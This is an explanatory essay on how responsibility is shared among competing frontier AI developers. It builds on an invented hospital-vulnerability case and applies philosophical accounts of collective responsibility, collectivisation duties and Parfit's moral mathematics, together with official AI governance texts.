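# Shared Responsibility Among AI Developers

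## What does it mean to say that AI developers share responsibility?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable AI models. These frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investment, and their models' effects on the world depend partly on what all of them do. Shared responsibility is responsibility that several parties bear for one outcome, with each bearing its own part. Governments and companies use this phrase or similar ones in official texts on AI, but they do not all mean the same thing.

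Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each have a new model nearly ready. The models are good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Each company has planned twelve weeks of safety work before release. After that work, attackers using any one of the models would find about 10 new serious flaws a month in the programs that hospitals run. Then each company hears that the others may release early, and all three cut the work to six weeks. Attackers now find about 40 flaws a month with each model, and the flaws differ from model to model. The people who maintain the hospital programs can repair 100 a month. One rushed release would have led to 60 flaws a month and two would have led to 90, so the maintainers could have kept up in either case. Three lead to 120, so unrepaired flaws accumulate, attackers break into one hospital after another,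 and some patients die.

The case is invented, but critics see the same pressure in the real industry. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, spoke of "race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making by frontier AI developers" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

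### Causing a harm, answering for it, preventing it

Who caused the deaths is a question of fact. The attackers did, and so did all three companies: take away any one of the rushed releases and the total drops to 90, which the maintainers can handle. No single release would have been enough. (If a fourth company had rushed out a similar model, the total would have been 160, and any one of the four could have held back without saving the hospitals. Each of the four would then have an excuse that A, B and C lack.)

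Being answerable for the deaths depends on more than having helped cause them. People discharge this backward-looking responsibility by accepting blame, apologising or paying compensation. If A had no means of learning that B and C were also rushing, then A contributed just as much to the harm but deserves less blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) also distinguishes causal responsibility from blameworthiness.

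Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. It can fall on parties that caused nothing, such as a regulator with the power to delay a release. A company can fail in this duty even if no harm results. If the maintainers had happened to hire more people that month and had dealt with all 120 flaws, there would be no victims to compensate, but A, B and C would still have risked other people's lives. A chief executive who promises to "take responsibility" for AI could therefore mean paying for harm afterwards or acting beforehand to prevent it.

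If responsibility for the hospital attacks is shared, A, B and C are each responsible for cutting their own safety work, and their shares need not be equal. Collective responsibility belongs to the group as a whole and is more than the sum of its members' shares. According to the Stanford entry, shared responsibility attaches to discrete individuals, as personal responsibility does, while collective responsibility does not. Treating companies as individuals is a further assumption, because a company is itself a group. But it is a group agent, meaning a group organised well enough to form aims and act on them.

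A small change to the case shows why the distinction matters. Suppose each company keeps its release plans secret, checks its own model, correctly finds that 40 flaws a month is well within what the maintainers can repair, and releases the model in good faith. If shared responsibility is the only kind, it is hard to identify anything that anyone did wrong. Someone who believes in collective responsibility can say that the three companies together failed to add up their numbers, and that this failure remains even if each company can justify its own conduct.

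A sceptic could reasonably reply that each company knew it had rivals with similar models, so each should have asked what they were planning. On this view, the fault lies with the individual companies, and treating them as a group adds nothing. The sceptic can also point out that A, B and C have no common board and no procedure for making decisions together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* introduces the subject with examples that include corporate fraud and defective products. Collective responsibility is harder to establish for three rivals than in those cases, where an organisation usually causes the harm.

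### Why none of them waits

Suppose A alone goes back to twelve weeks of safety work. The total falls to 90 and the hospitals are safe. B and C benefit too, since they avoid the scandal, but only A loses customers, who go to B and C in the meantime. B and C are free riding, which means they benefit from another party's sacrifice without sharing in it. Each company would prefer that one of the others wait. And because the worst of the harm falls on patients rather than the companies, A may prefer to ship even when it is certain that the others will ship too.

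So all three ship six weeks early. None gains a lead over the others, and all face lawsuits and lose the public's trust in their products. If they had all waited, they would have kept the same places in the market without the scandal. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It can arise even when no one is malicious or mistaken about the risks.

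People at real AI companies have described their position in much the same way. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight. They were asking for a way to slow every company at once, although each of their employers could already slow its own development.

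Developers can resist the pressure to rush, however. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Pacing here means increasing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. We can learn little from one halted rollout about how long a company could wait while its rivals did not, but it is evidence against the claim that a developer in a competitive market has no choice.

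A collective action problem explains why A, B and C behave as they do. The philosophy of shared responsibility helps answer the separate question of whether it excuses them.

### Liability, care and justification

Eva Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three dimensions of responsibility. The first is authorship and liability, which means that people are liable for the results of their own actions. Her example is a developer who gave too little thought to the risk of racial discrimination while programming a system and must answer for the damage. The second is care for a task, such as a start-up's duty to comply with European data protection law and the European Union's AI Act. The third is justification, the duty to give the people one's actions affect reasons that they can understand and examine.

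In the hospital case, liability determines who compensates the families. Care concerns whose job it was to monitor the total number of flaws. Justification concerns what A could say to a patient's widow, who probably would not accept "B was about to ship" as a reason.

Buddeberg holds that the debate about AI concentrates on authorship, liability and, to some extent, justification, and leaves out care for a task. She offers this as an observation, without surveying the literature, and it seems to fit moral philosophy better than law. The AI Act assigns companies many tasks in advance, and Buddeberg welcomes the European rules because they rely on regulation and not only on liability. But the hospital case does show the gap she describes, since every company had someone in charge of testing its own model but nobody had the task of adding 40, 40 and 40.

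Her remedy goes further than handing out more tasks, and she builds it from two older theories. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel held that people who can reason with one another share a co-responsibility that comes before any particular assignment. They are responsible for discovering problems, getting them discussed, and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. On this view, A, B and C cannot excuse themselves by saying "it was nobody's job", because they and everyone else who could have noticed the problem had a duty to make it somebody's job.

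The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young began with the example of sweatshops. A worker in a clothing factory suffers from the decisions of owners, brands, shoppers and officials, few of whom intend any harm. Young thought the liability model handles such cases badly because it gives people too many excuses. They can plead ignorance, shift blame to their employers, or say that competition and economic pressure left them powerless. In her "social connection model", everyone whose actions help produce or maintain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and Young meant it to supplement liability.

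A, B and C would defend themselves by citing competitive pressure. On Young's account, that pressure may reduce their blame for shipping early, but it does not remove their duty to work with others to change the conditions that reward early shipping. This demands a lot of a company, because careful safety work on its own model is not enough if it leaves those conditions as they are.

This is difficult to apply to frontier developers. Young's model includes states, producers, consumers and even the exploited workers themselves, and Buddeberg's is equally broad, including users of AI and citizens at large. Responsibility shared by so many can easily go unmet. Buddeberg's answer, taken from Young, is that each party's share depends on its position and power to act. By that measure the developers' share must be large, since Buddeberg describes the power of the AI corporations as unprecedented.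 She is also wary of letting them define their own share, and suspects that some of the industry's calls for regulation are motivated more by profit than by moral concern. Her account still gives no method for comparing one company's share with another's, and her main subject is injustice, such as the conditions of the low-paid workers who label training data. Competition between developers comes up mostly as background. The closest she comes to the hospital case is a remark comparing military AI to the nuclear arms race, because the possibility that one side will use such systems seems to force the others to develop them.

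### How official texts word the principle

In June 2019, a Chinese national expert committee published eight principles for a new generation of AI, the sixth of which is titled "Shared responsibility" in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). It calls for developers, users and other interested parties to have "a strong sense of social responsibility and self-discipline", and for an accountability mechanism to "clarify the responsibilities of developers, users, beneficiaries, etc." The committee thus treated responsibility as divided but left the division to be specified later. The principles address everyone involved in AI development but contain no penalties, and AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes them as "aspirational". A Chinese industry alliance also drafted a "Joint Pledge" on self-discipline,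 available in a second DigiChina *Translation* (2019), but it was a draft for comment and did not bind any company.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. All 193 member states voted for it or assented to it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The stated aims of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) include enabling stakeholders "to take shared responsibility" and safeguarding the interests of present and future generations. The text is more exact than the Chinese one about who bears responsibility. Ethical responsibility and liability for decisions and actions based on an AI system should ultimately fall on AI actors, "corresponding to their role". An AI actor is anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's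 life, from researchers and companies to end users. States apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and for companies it is ethical guidance.

In the same text, UNESCO also asks states to make sure that responsibility can always be traced to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Companies A, B and C are each legal entities, but they don't form one together. UNESCO's "shared responsibility" therefore has to mean that each party bears its own part, rather than that they are responsible collectively, unless the rivals first set up a body that can answer for them all.

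The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, sets out principles for AI in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024). Under the recommendation, AI actors are accountable, "based on their roles" and on the context, for making sure that their systems work properly and for following the other principles, as far as the state of the art allows. The principles do not use the phrase "shared responsibility". The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best, and it calls on companies to follow the principles.

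The OECD deliberately chose the word "accountability". Its commentary, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, explains that "liability" generally refers to adverse legal consequences, while "responsibility" can mean merely a causal link between an actor and an outcome. "Accountability" suggests an expectation that guides conduct, lets people explain the reasons for their decisions, and leads them to do better after a bad result. This covers much of what Buddeberg means by care and justification, so the neglect she complains of is less visible in intergovernmental texts than in the debate she describes.

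Dividing responsibility by role works fairly well along a supply chain, where it helps separate a developer's responsibilities from those of a hospital that installs its product. It is much less useful for companies A, B and C, which all have the same role. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* describes each actor as accountable for the proper functioning of "their AI systems", and in the good-faith version of the case each company could show that its own system stayed within safe limits. Under the OECD recommendation, AI actors should also cooperate with one another to manage risks, but only "as appropriate".

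The newer *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) comes closer to addressing the problem between rivals. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November 2026. It deals more with developers' conduct than the earlier principles do, and like the White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", it relies on the signatories to keep their word. The declaration refers to "our collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions" and acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Its operative part then returns to responsibility "for all actors in the AI ecosystem, based on their role".

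But the signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and other warning signs, including between AI companies. With such an exchange in place, somebody might have added up the three 40s. The declaration commits its signatories to very little on whether to build one. They see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

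## Can competing firms be responsible together when no single body speaks for them?

Taken literally, the Paris declaration's phrase "our collective responsibility" requires a group that can bear responsibility as a group. Many philosophers think a single company can do that, but far fewer would say the same of an industry whose members have no shared way of making decisions. However, the philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that we can blame people for failing to organise themselves when they should have, and her argument fits a small set of AI developers rather well.

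### What makes a group answerable

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the loss. In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) takes this case from Philip Pettit, with whom he developed a theory of group agents, and asks whether the company itself could have been held responsible for the deaths.

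It is tempting to argue that someone must be responsible for so large a harm, that no individual fits, and therefore that the group is responsible. List rejects this as a non sequitur, because morality may simply leave gaps. If pedestrians in a town centre converge by freak chance and some are hurt in the crush, although nobody was careless, there is no further culprit called "the pedestrians". He therefore starts from conditions that any responsible agent must meet, human or not:

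- It has beliefs and aims and acts on them, and it can judge its own choices right or wrong and let those judgements guide it.
- It has the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to that information.
- It has freedom and control over what it chooses.

A company can meet all of these if it is organised in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter French, whose 1984 book List treats as the classic work on corporate responsibility, identified three relevant features: mechanisms for choosing a course of action rationally, enforced standards of conduct that are stricter than those of the wider community, and defined roles that give certain people certain powers. He called a group of this kind a conglomerate, whose identity is more than a list of its current members, unlike a crowd, which is only an aggregate, "merely a collection of people".

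List uses the example of a court of three judges to explain why a company's decision should not be treated as the sum of its members' decisions. The example applies easily to an AI developer. Suppose company A has a release board of three directors, and its rule is to release a model only if testing is complete, the safeguards work and the hospitals have had fair warning.

| | Testing complete? | Safeguards work? | Hospitals warned? | Release? |
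|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three questions and lets the answers settle the release, the model ships, although every director thinks it should not. We can't blame any of them for wanting to ship it. The decision came out of the procedure, and the procedure is the company's. (Somebody designed it, of course, and List allows that founders, directors and managers can bear responsibility of their own for the roles they knowingly played.)

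### One developer, then all of them

A frontier developer easily meets most of List's conditions. It tests its own models and employs people who can interpret the results. It also has real choices, as OpenAI's halted rollout showed. Its capacity for moral judgement is more doubtful, since a company can publish principles and ignore them when it releases a model. List thinks this capacity depends on how people design the company, and he suggests that the law could require a good design. A powerful group agent, such as a ferry company, would have to show that its procedures made it fit to answer for its actions before it received a charter or licence to operate in a high-stakes field.

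Taken together, the frontier developers do much worse on List's conditions. Each company has its own view of the risk, but they have no joint procedure for forming a shared one, and in the hospital case nobody knows the total. The industry as a whole also never chooses to release anything. List expects random collections of people to fall short on every condition, and on these facts the developers do too.

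Competing AI firms are hardly a random collection, though. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Larry May used the term "putative group" for an aggregate with enough potential leadership and solidarity to set up a proper decision procedure. A few large companies that already sign joint declarations have the potential leadership, but they may lack the solidarity.

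A pact to slow down would not by itself turn competing AI developers into a group agent. List distinguishes group agency from ordinary cooperation, in which the parties still act as separate agents, as when they help pay for a public good despite the temptation to free ride. To become a group agent, the developers would need something closer to a standing body that could make decisions for all of them.

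### Are persons the only ones to blame?

H. D. Lewis, a Welsh philosopher writing in 1948 with German war guilt in mind, held that only individuals bear moral responsibility and that people are guilty only for conduct they themselves thought wrong. He called collective responsibility "barbarous". Jan Narveson argued more mildly in 2002 that only individuals have moral agency, so nothing else "can literally be the bearer of full responsibility". On either view, a company cannot form a bad intention because it has no mind, so we should look for the people who did.

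Defenders of collective responsibility often answer that we blame groups all the time. David Cooper made this point in 1968, and added that we cannot translate claims about a club or a nation into claims about particular people, because the group survives changes of membership. French observed that some descriptions, such as "disbanded", are true only of groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both replies, but neither establishes much on its own. Cooper accepted that our habits of blame might be misguided, and a group can disband without being capable of guilt.

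The release board is a better answer to Narveson, because it produces a decision that no director favoured. List also points out that economists explain what firms do by attributing aims and beliefs to them. He argues that if such an attribution is indispensable to a science, we have reason to think it true until we find good reason to reject it. An individualist can accept all this and still deny that having aims and beliefs makes something an appropriate target of *moral* blame. List replies that nothing prevents a company from having procedures for moral judgement, which seems right but leaves open how many companies have them.

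Lewis's worry about fairness is harder to answer. If a court fines company A, the cost falls on shareholders and staff, including engineers who argued against the release. French held that blaming the company neither entails blaming any given member nor clears anyone, but this addresses guilt, not who bears the penalty. Björn Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, insists that an account of group blame must identify individuals who can justly share that blame, since sanctions on a group inevitably fall on its members.

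The dispute matters less for rival companies than one might expect, because even someone who agrees with Lewis can say that the chief executives of A, B and C should have called one another.

### Strangers who fail to organise

Held's paper, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, is about people with no organisation. In one of her cases, passengers in a subway car watch one person beat up another and do nothing. Hans Bernhard Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, changes the case so that the attacker is stronger than any single passenger. Anyone who intervenes alone will probably get hurt, but two people acting together could stop him. We would blame each passenger for not trying to recruit another, though not for declining to confront him alone. Held goes further and argues that the passengers, as a collection, are responsible for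 failing to act as a group.

In another case, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. None of them can rescue him alone. They argue about what to do first and how to organise themselves, and he bleeds to death. The right course was not obvious here, so it would be harsh to blame them for missing it. But any reasonable person could see that they needed to act together and to have some way of deciding how. Held concludes that this collection of people was responsible for "failing to transform itself into an organized group".

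She argues that an organised group's responsibility does not automatically pass to each member, because a method of decision stands between the members and the outcome. A collection of strangers has no such method and is nothing more than the people in it, so if it is responsible, each of them is too, though perhaps in very different proportions.

The hospital case resembles Schmid's attacker once a fourth company, D, joins in, because one company can't prevent the harm alone but two can. If one of the four goes back to twelve weeks of safety work, the total is still 130 new flaws a month, more than the maintainers can repair. If two do, the total falls to 100 and the hospitals are barely safe. If a company made the excuse that waiting alone would have saved nobody, Held would reply that each company should have looked for another to wait with it.

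The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her verdict on the collapsed building as puzzling, because if responsibility passes entirely to three individuals, there seems to be no reason to blame the group as well. The trapped man also needed one person with the sense to tie a tourniquet, not a committee to deliberate. The objection is fair in that case, but it is less effective against the four companies, because none of them could have taken the missing action alone.

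Schmid raises a more awkward objection to Held's claim that a group's responsibility reaches every member. If one passenger calls the police and asks the others for help, but they all look away, the passengers have still failed as a group. Yet the one who called belongs to that group and did nothing wrong. Schmid thinks the failure is "ours" when we are jointly aware of what is happening and what we ought to do about it, and that the blame then passes to those who refused. On this view, a developer that sincerely sought an agreement but found no partner would not be to blame.

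Held's later work gives less support for calling an industry guilty. In 1998 she named states and corporations as "among the first candidates for group responsibility" but wrote of the responsibility of random gatherings as distributed among their members. Radenovic (2024) calls that wording "careless" at best, arguing that people who calmly watch someone drown do not divide the responsibility among themselves.

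Petersson asks instead why the strangers failed to act. Two strangers could have lifted a girder off an injured man together, but they didn't, and he died. If they had no way to communicate, nobody is to blame. If one refused to consider what the two of them could do together, that person is individually to blame. If both considered it and agreed to lift at the same moment, but argued over whether to lift on "three" or on "ten" until the man died, they may be responsible as a pair, because each was acting on a view of what the two of them could do together.

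Frontier developers can communicate, at least in public, so they can't excuse themselves by saying they had no way to talk. A company that prepares for its rivals' release plans but never discusses them resembles the person who won't think about the girder as a job for two. The Paris signatories, who see value in exploring whether a mechanism would help, are closer to the pair arguing over the count. Petersson's view oddly implies that companies become collectively responsible by coming close to cooperation, while those that stay away are responsible only for themselves. But the companies that stay away are still at fault for refusing to consider joint action.

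### A duty to form the group

Held judges responsibility after the harm, while the philosopher Stephanie Collins asks what people owe one another beforehand. Her argument in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) starts from two premises. The first is that only moral agents can have duties to act, and an unstructured set of people is not an agent. The second is that agents can have duties only over actions they are able to perform, so an individual can hardly have a duty to do what only a group could do. Together, these premises seem to imply that nobody had any duty towards the man under the girder. Collins's solution is that each person has a "collectivisation duty" to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to act. She counts structured groups as moral agents, so a company can have a duty to take steps towards forming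 a larger group with its rivals.

Her 2019 book *Group Duties* sorts groups into three kinds. Collectives have a decision procedure, coalitions have a shared goal but no procedure, and combinations have neither. Frontier developers are at most a coalition. She writes that members of coalitions and combinations have a duty to be "responsive to the others", aiming either to bring about the outcome or to form a collective. Responsiveness means acting towards others in ways meant to get them to respond to the reasons they have. But according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also requires that no other group be better able to meet the need.

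That condition could relieve AI companies of much of their responsibility. If governments can slow every developer at once, and developers can reach only an imperfect agreement, governments are better able to act, and the companies' duty may shrink to helping them. But Elizabeth Kahn argues in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics* that those likely to contribute to structural injustice in the future have precautionary duties now to prevent their own contribution, including duties to collectivise. Her subject is injustice in world politics, but the same reasoning would require more of AI companies than helping governments. Unlike Held's passengers, who did not start the beating, the companies help create the danger in the hospital case, because their own models bring the flaws to light.

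In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Gunnar Björnsson argues that Collins is wrong to deny duties to unorganised groups. He describes strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. One starts wading out, others follow, each coordinates with the people alongside, and together they form a human chain and bring everyone back safely without ever adopting a procedure. Collins's case for requiring a procedure depends on the claim that fulfilling a duty means having made a decision. Björnsson's counterexample is a poor woman who finds a stranger's wallet and never considers keeping it. She fulfils a duty without deciding anything, in the ordinary sense of "deciding". If we broaden the word to cover her, it also covers the people on the beach. Appealing to speed doesn't help Collins either, because some parliamentary procedures take years and the strangers may need only moments.

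When people say "The strangers ought to save the swimmer," Collins takes them to mean that each stranger has a duty to coordinate. Björnsson replies that, on this reading, the sentence is sometimes true, and the strangers do have a duty as a group, derived from its members' duties. His account seems to describe better how people talk, but he concedes most of what Collins needs, because the basic duties still belong to agents.

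The disagreement makes little difference to what company A should do before the four releases. It matters more for judging the companies afterwards, for example if A urged a joint delay and B, C and D refused. For Collins, A did its duty and the others did not, and saying that "the industry" failed in its duty is shorthand for that. For Björnsson, the four also had a duty together, which they failed to meet. Held would also blame the four as a collection, and unless Schmid is right, A would share some of that blame.

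### What each developer would owe now

If Held or Collins is right, each frontier developer already has work to do:

- It should help find out what the coming releases will do in combination. That means telling its rivals, or somebody they all trust, enough about its own model for the sum to be done.
- It should announce the terms on which it would wait. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, argues that individuals have a duty to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good that way than separately. "We will take twelve weeks if one other company does" is a signal of this sort, and in the four-company case two such offers would protect the hospitals.
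- It should propose a way of deciding how much testing is enough and who checks, and answer the proposals that rivals make.
- It should accept a workable procedure even if it would have preferred another. To hold out for a better one is to argue about "three" and "ten".
- Where the companies cannot lawfully or credibly agree among themselves, it should ask governments to do the organising.

None of this means A must wait alone while three others rush, just as a passenger need not tackle the attacker alone. But in the original case with three companies, one company's restraint was enough, so A cannot use the lack of a partner as an excuse there.

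The list's weakness is that a company can follow it insincerely. It can make an offer it knows its rivals will refuse, or call for a treaty it expects no government to sign. Schmid's blameless passenger did everything possible short of risking her life, and a company does not meet that demanding standard by issuing a press release.

### Compared with climate change

People readily say that rich countries have a duty to prevent catastrophic climate change, which Björnsson uses as an example of a duty we ascribe to an unorganised group. The case for holding AI developers jointly responsible is stronger in some respects. On Petersson's account, whole populations usually escape blame because some members do not know what joint action could achieve and others have no means of starting it. Most individual carbon emitters have a similar excuse. Frontier developers are few, each has its own decision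 procedure, and their executives know how to reach one another. They also know about the danger, and the Paris signatories admitted that no company can manage it alone, which comes close to conceding Held's premise that the need for joint action is obvious.

It is much less obvious what they should do together. Scientists can measure carbon emissions, and governments broadly agree that the total must fall, but AI developers disagree about how dangerous the next model will be and which safety work would help. Their situation is therefore more like the collapsed building than the subway car, and it is fair to blame them for not creating a way to decide, rather than for not slowing down. Another difficulty is that an agreement among today's frontier developers does not bind a company that reaches the frontier next year.

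Competition raises a deeper problem for Collins. As Björnsson quotes her, an unorganised group can bring something about only if, once enough members do their part, each will do its own in a way that reliably secures the result. Passengers have little reason to stay seated once others have stood up, but a company is tempted to free ride once its rivals have done their part. If that temptation is strong enough, the developers lack the ability that the duty presupposes, unless they can first agree on checks or penalties that make waiting safe.

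## How much responsibility falls on each firm, and does it matter that a rival would build the same system?

If four AI developers are together responsible for a harm, someone still has to work out how much responsibility falls on each. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson was writing about people inside a government, where there is at least a chain of command to trace, but rival companies have no such chain between them.

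### When no company made the difference

In the four-company version of the hospital case, a careful release lets attackers find 10 new flaws a month, a rushed release lets them find 40, and the maintainers can repair 100 a month.

| Companies that rush | New flaws a month | Can the maintainers keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Yes |
| One | 70 | Yes |
| Two | 100 | Just |
| Three | 130 | No |
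| Four | 160 | No |

All four companies rush. Assume for simplicity that any growing backlog lets attackers into the same hospitals and causes the same 20 patients to die, so that 130 flaws a month do as much harm as 160. Each company can then truthfully say that those 20 people would have died even if it had waited. If this excuses all four, the result is what the philosophers Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void, in which several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible.

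Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because each person it shifts responsibility to could say the same, until nobody was left responsible. Under the usual test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. When there are more causes than the harm required, Thompson also counts an act that would have been necessary if the surplus had been absent. If D had not rushed, A's rush would have been one of exactly three, and without it the patients would have lived. The same reasoning applies to each of the others.

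He also recommends describing the harm more narrowly. Many people contributed to the 20 deaths, but only company A decided to cut its testing from twelve weeks to six. Braham and van Hees call it fragmented responsibility when different people answer for different features of one outcome. An investigator might try to divide up the hospital attacks that way, tracing each break-in to the model that found the flaw. This would work only partly, because the maintainers have limited hours, and the time they spent on a flaw found by A's model may be the reason they never reached one found by B's model that led to a death.

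A's plea also depends on 130 flaws being as bad as 160. The backlog grows by 30 a month with three rushed releases and by 60 with four, so a company that waited would have halved that growth. If more unrepaired flaws mean more break-ins, waiting would probably have spared some hospitals, and "it made no difference" would be false. This is worth checking before turning to philosophy, because a company has good reason to describe a graded harm as all-or-nothing.

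### What the companies do together

Sometimes, though, a rival really would build the same system. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. If we judge each shot only by its own effects, neither gunman harmed him and neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit counts judging acts this way among five mistakes in "moral mathematics". He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it and other acts together cause harm.

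In Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers case, a thousand torturers each start with one victim. Each torturer turns his victim's switch a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends the day in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

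Parfit thinks that each of these "harmless torturers" acts just as wrongly as in the old days, and he considers two explanations. One is that harms too small to notice are still harms, and a tiny pain inflicted on each of a thousand people adds up to a great deal. The other is that each torturer belongs to a group whose members together inflict severe pain. Parfit believes in unnoticeable harms, but he prefers the second explanation because more people can accept it, including many who think that a lone torturer does nothing wrong if he turns the switches once on victims already in pain from natural causes.

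Frontier developers are more like the gunmen than the torturers, because each developer has a large effect. The torturers are a better match for what happens inside a company. If a company cuts its safety work from twelve weeks to six, the cut may consist of dozens of skipped tests, and the engineer who skipped any one of them could say that skipping it hardly mattered.

Any argument that a group caused harm together needs a rule for who is in the group, or it would include bystanders. Parfit's rule picks the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This works well for the two gunmen, but among the four companies it picks out six different pairs, because any two companies could have saved the hospitals by waiting. The same problem arises in Parfit's example of five people who stand on a platform to raise a lift full of trapped miners, when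 the weight of four would have been enough. None of the five made a difference, but Parfit still says that the five together saved the miners. By the same reasoning, the four companies together harmed the patients.

What each party knows also matters. Parfit describes a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. Somebody who arrives with another pint when the cart is already full has no moral reason to add it. The same reasoning, applied to harm, would help company D's defence if A, B and C had already released their models and could not recall them, since D would be adding to a disaster that was already certain. It does not help a company that acts on a rumour that its rivals may release early, because they could still change their minds.

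A company may not have done enough even if it did the best it could given what the others were doing. Parfit holds that it should also have asked whether it belonged to a group that could have done better. In his view, it ought to have persuaded that group to do better if it could, and Company A needed to persuade only one other company.

### The chance of tipping the balance

Some philosophers answer the plea without mentioning groups. Company A does not know what its rivals will do, so it cannot be sure in advance that its choice makes no difference. Suppose A thinks that each of the other three will rush with probability *p*, independently of the others. A's choice determines whether the hospitals are in danger only if exactly two of the three rush, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

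If *p* is 50%, the chance is about 38%. If *p* is 90%, it is about 24%, and with 20 lives at stake, the expected toll of A's rush is nearly five deaths. Few companies would openly accept that for a six-week lead. But at 99% the chance falls to 3%, and at 100% it falls to zero. The more certain A is that everyone else will race, the weaker its reason to hold back, so a company that has convinced itself the race is inevitable would face no objection on these grounds.

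Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has criticised this approach for over a decade. In a short summary of her work in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance too small to matter in practice. For the second point she relies on Mark Budolfson, who argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that appealing to expected consequences cannot give plausible verdicts in many such cases.

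Nefsky later turned the criticism into a dilemma in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, which compares two drivers. Ms Lavish takes her large car out every Sunday for fun, flies constantly and heats an indoor pool. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives an old car to the woods. If the chance that one drive worsens climate change is too small to outweigh the pleasure of the drive, Lavish does nothing wrong. If the chance is large enough, Green's rare outing is as wrong as any of Lavish's, because the two trips can have the same expected harm and the same expected pleasure. Nefsky concludes that the duty is imperfect, meaning that people must keep their emissions low enough over time, but no single drive need be wrong.

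Only half of this dilemma is a problem for the four companies. An imperfect duty would let a usually careful developer rush a release now and then, which seems far too lenient if each rushed release has a one-in-four chance of being the fatal one. Nefsky would probably agree, since she grants that a strict ban on driving would be plausible if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm. The other half of the dilemma, in which the chance is too small to count, applies fully to a company that is certain its rivals will race.

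She thinks Parfit's appeal to groups faces the same problem. His account also makes each harmful contribution wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it, so it too condemns both Green and Lavish. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that telling people to do their part in a joint project doesn't help if they worry that their part is useless. If taking part only means expressing support, they could do that just as well by holding up a banner. An AI company can also express support for safety by signing a statement, then rush its next model in the same month.

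Her own answer is that an act can help bring something about without making the difference. People who vote in a large election often think of their vote as real progress towards a result, without imagining that it will decide the winner. The hospital case shows one way this could be true. If A waits while the other three rush, the total falls from 160 to 130. The hospitals are still in danger, but one more company could now save them by waiting, where before it would have taken two.

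### Dividing the harm into quarters

The Shapley value is game theorists' standard method for dividing up a result that several parties produced together. It treats the companies as rushing one after another, assigns the whole harm to the company whose step brings it about, and averages the results over every possible order. Four companies can line up in 24 orders. The harm always occurs when the third company rushes, and each company is third in six of the orders, so each bears a quarter of the responsibility. Together they are responsible for the whole harm, although no company could have prevented any of it by being the only one to wait.

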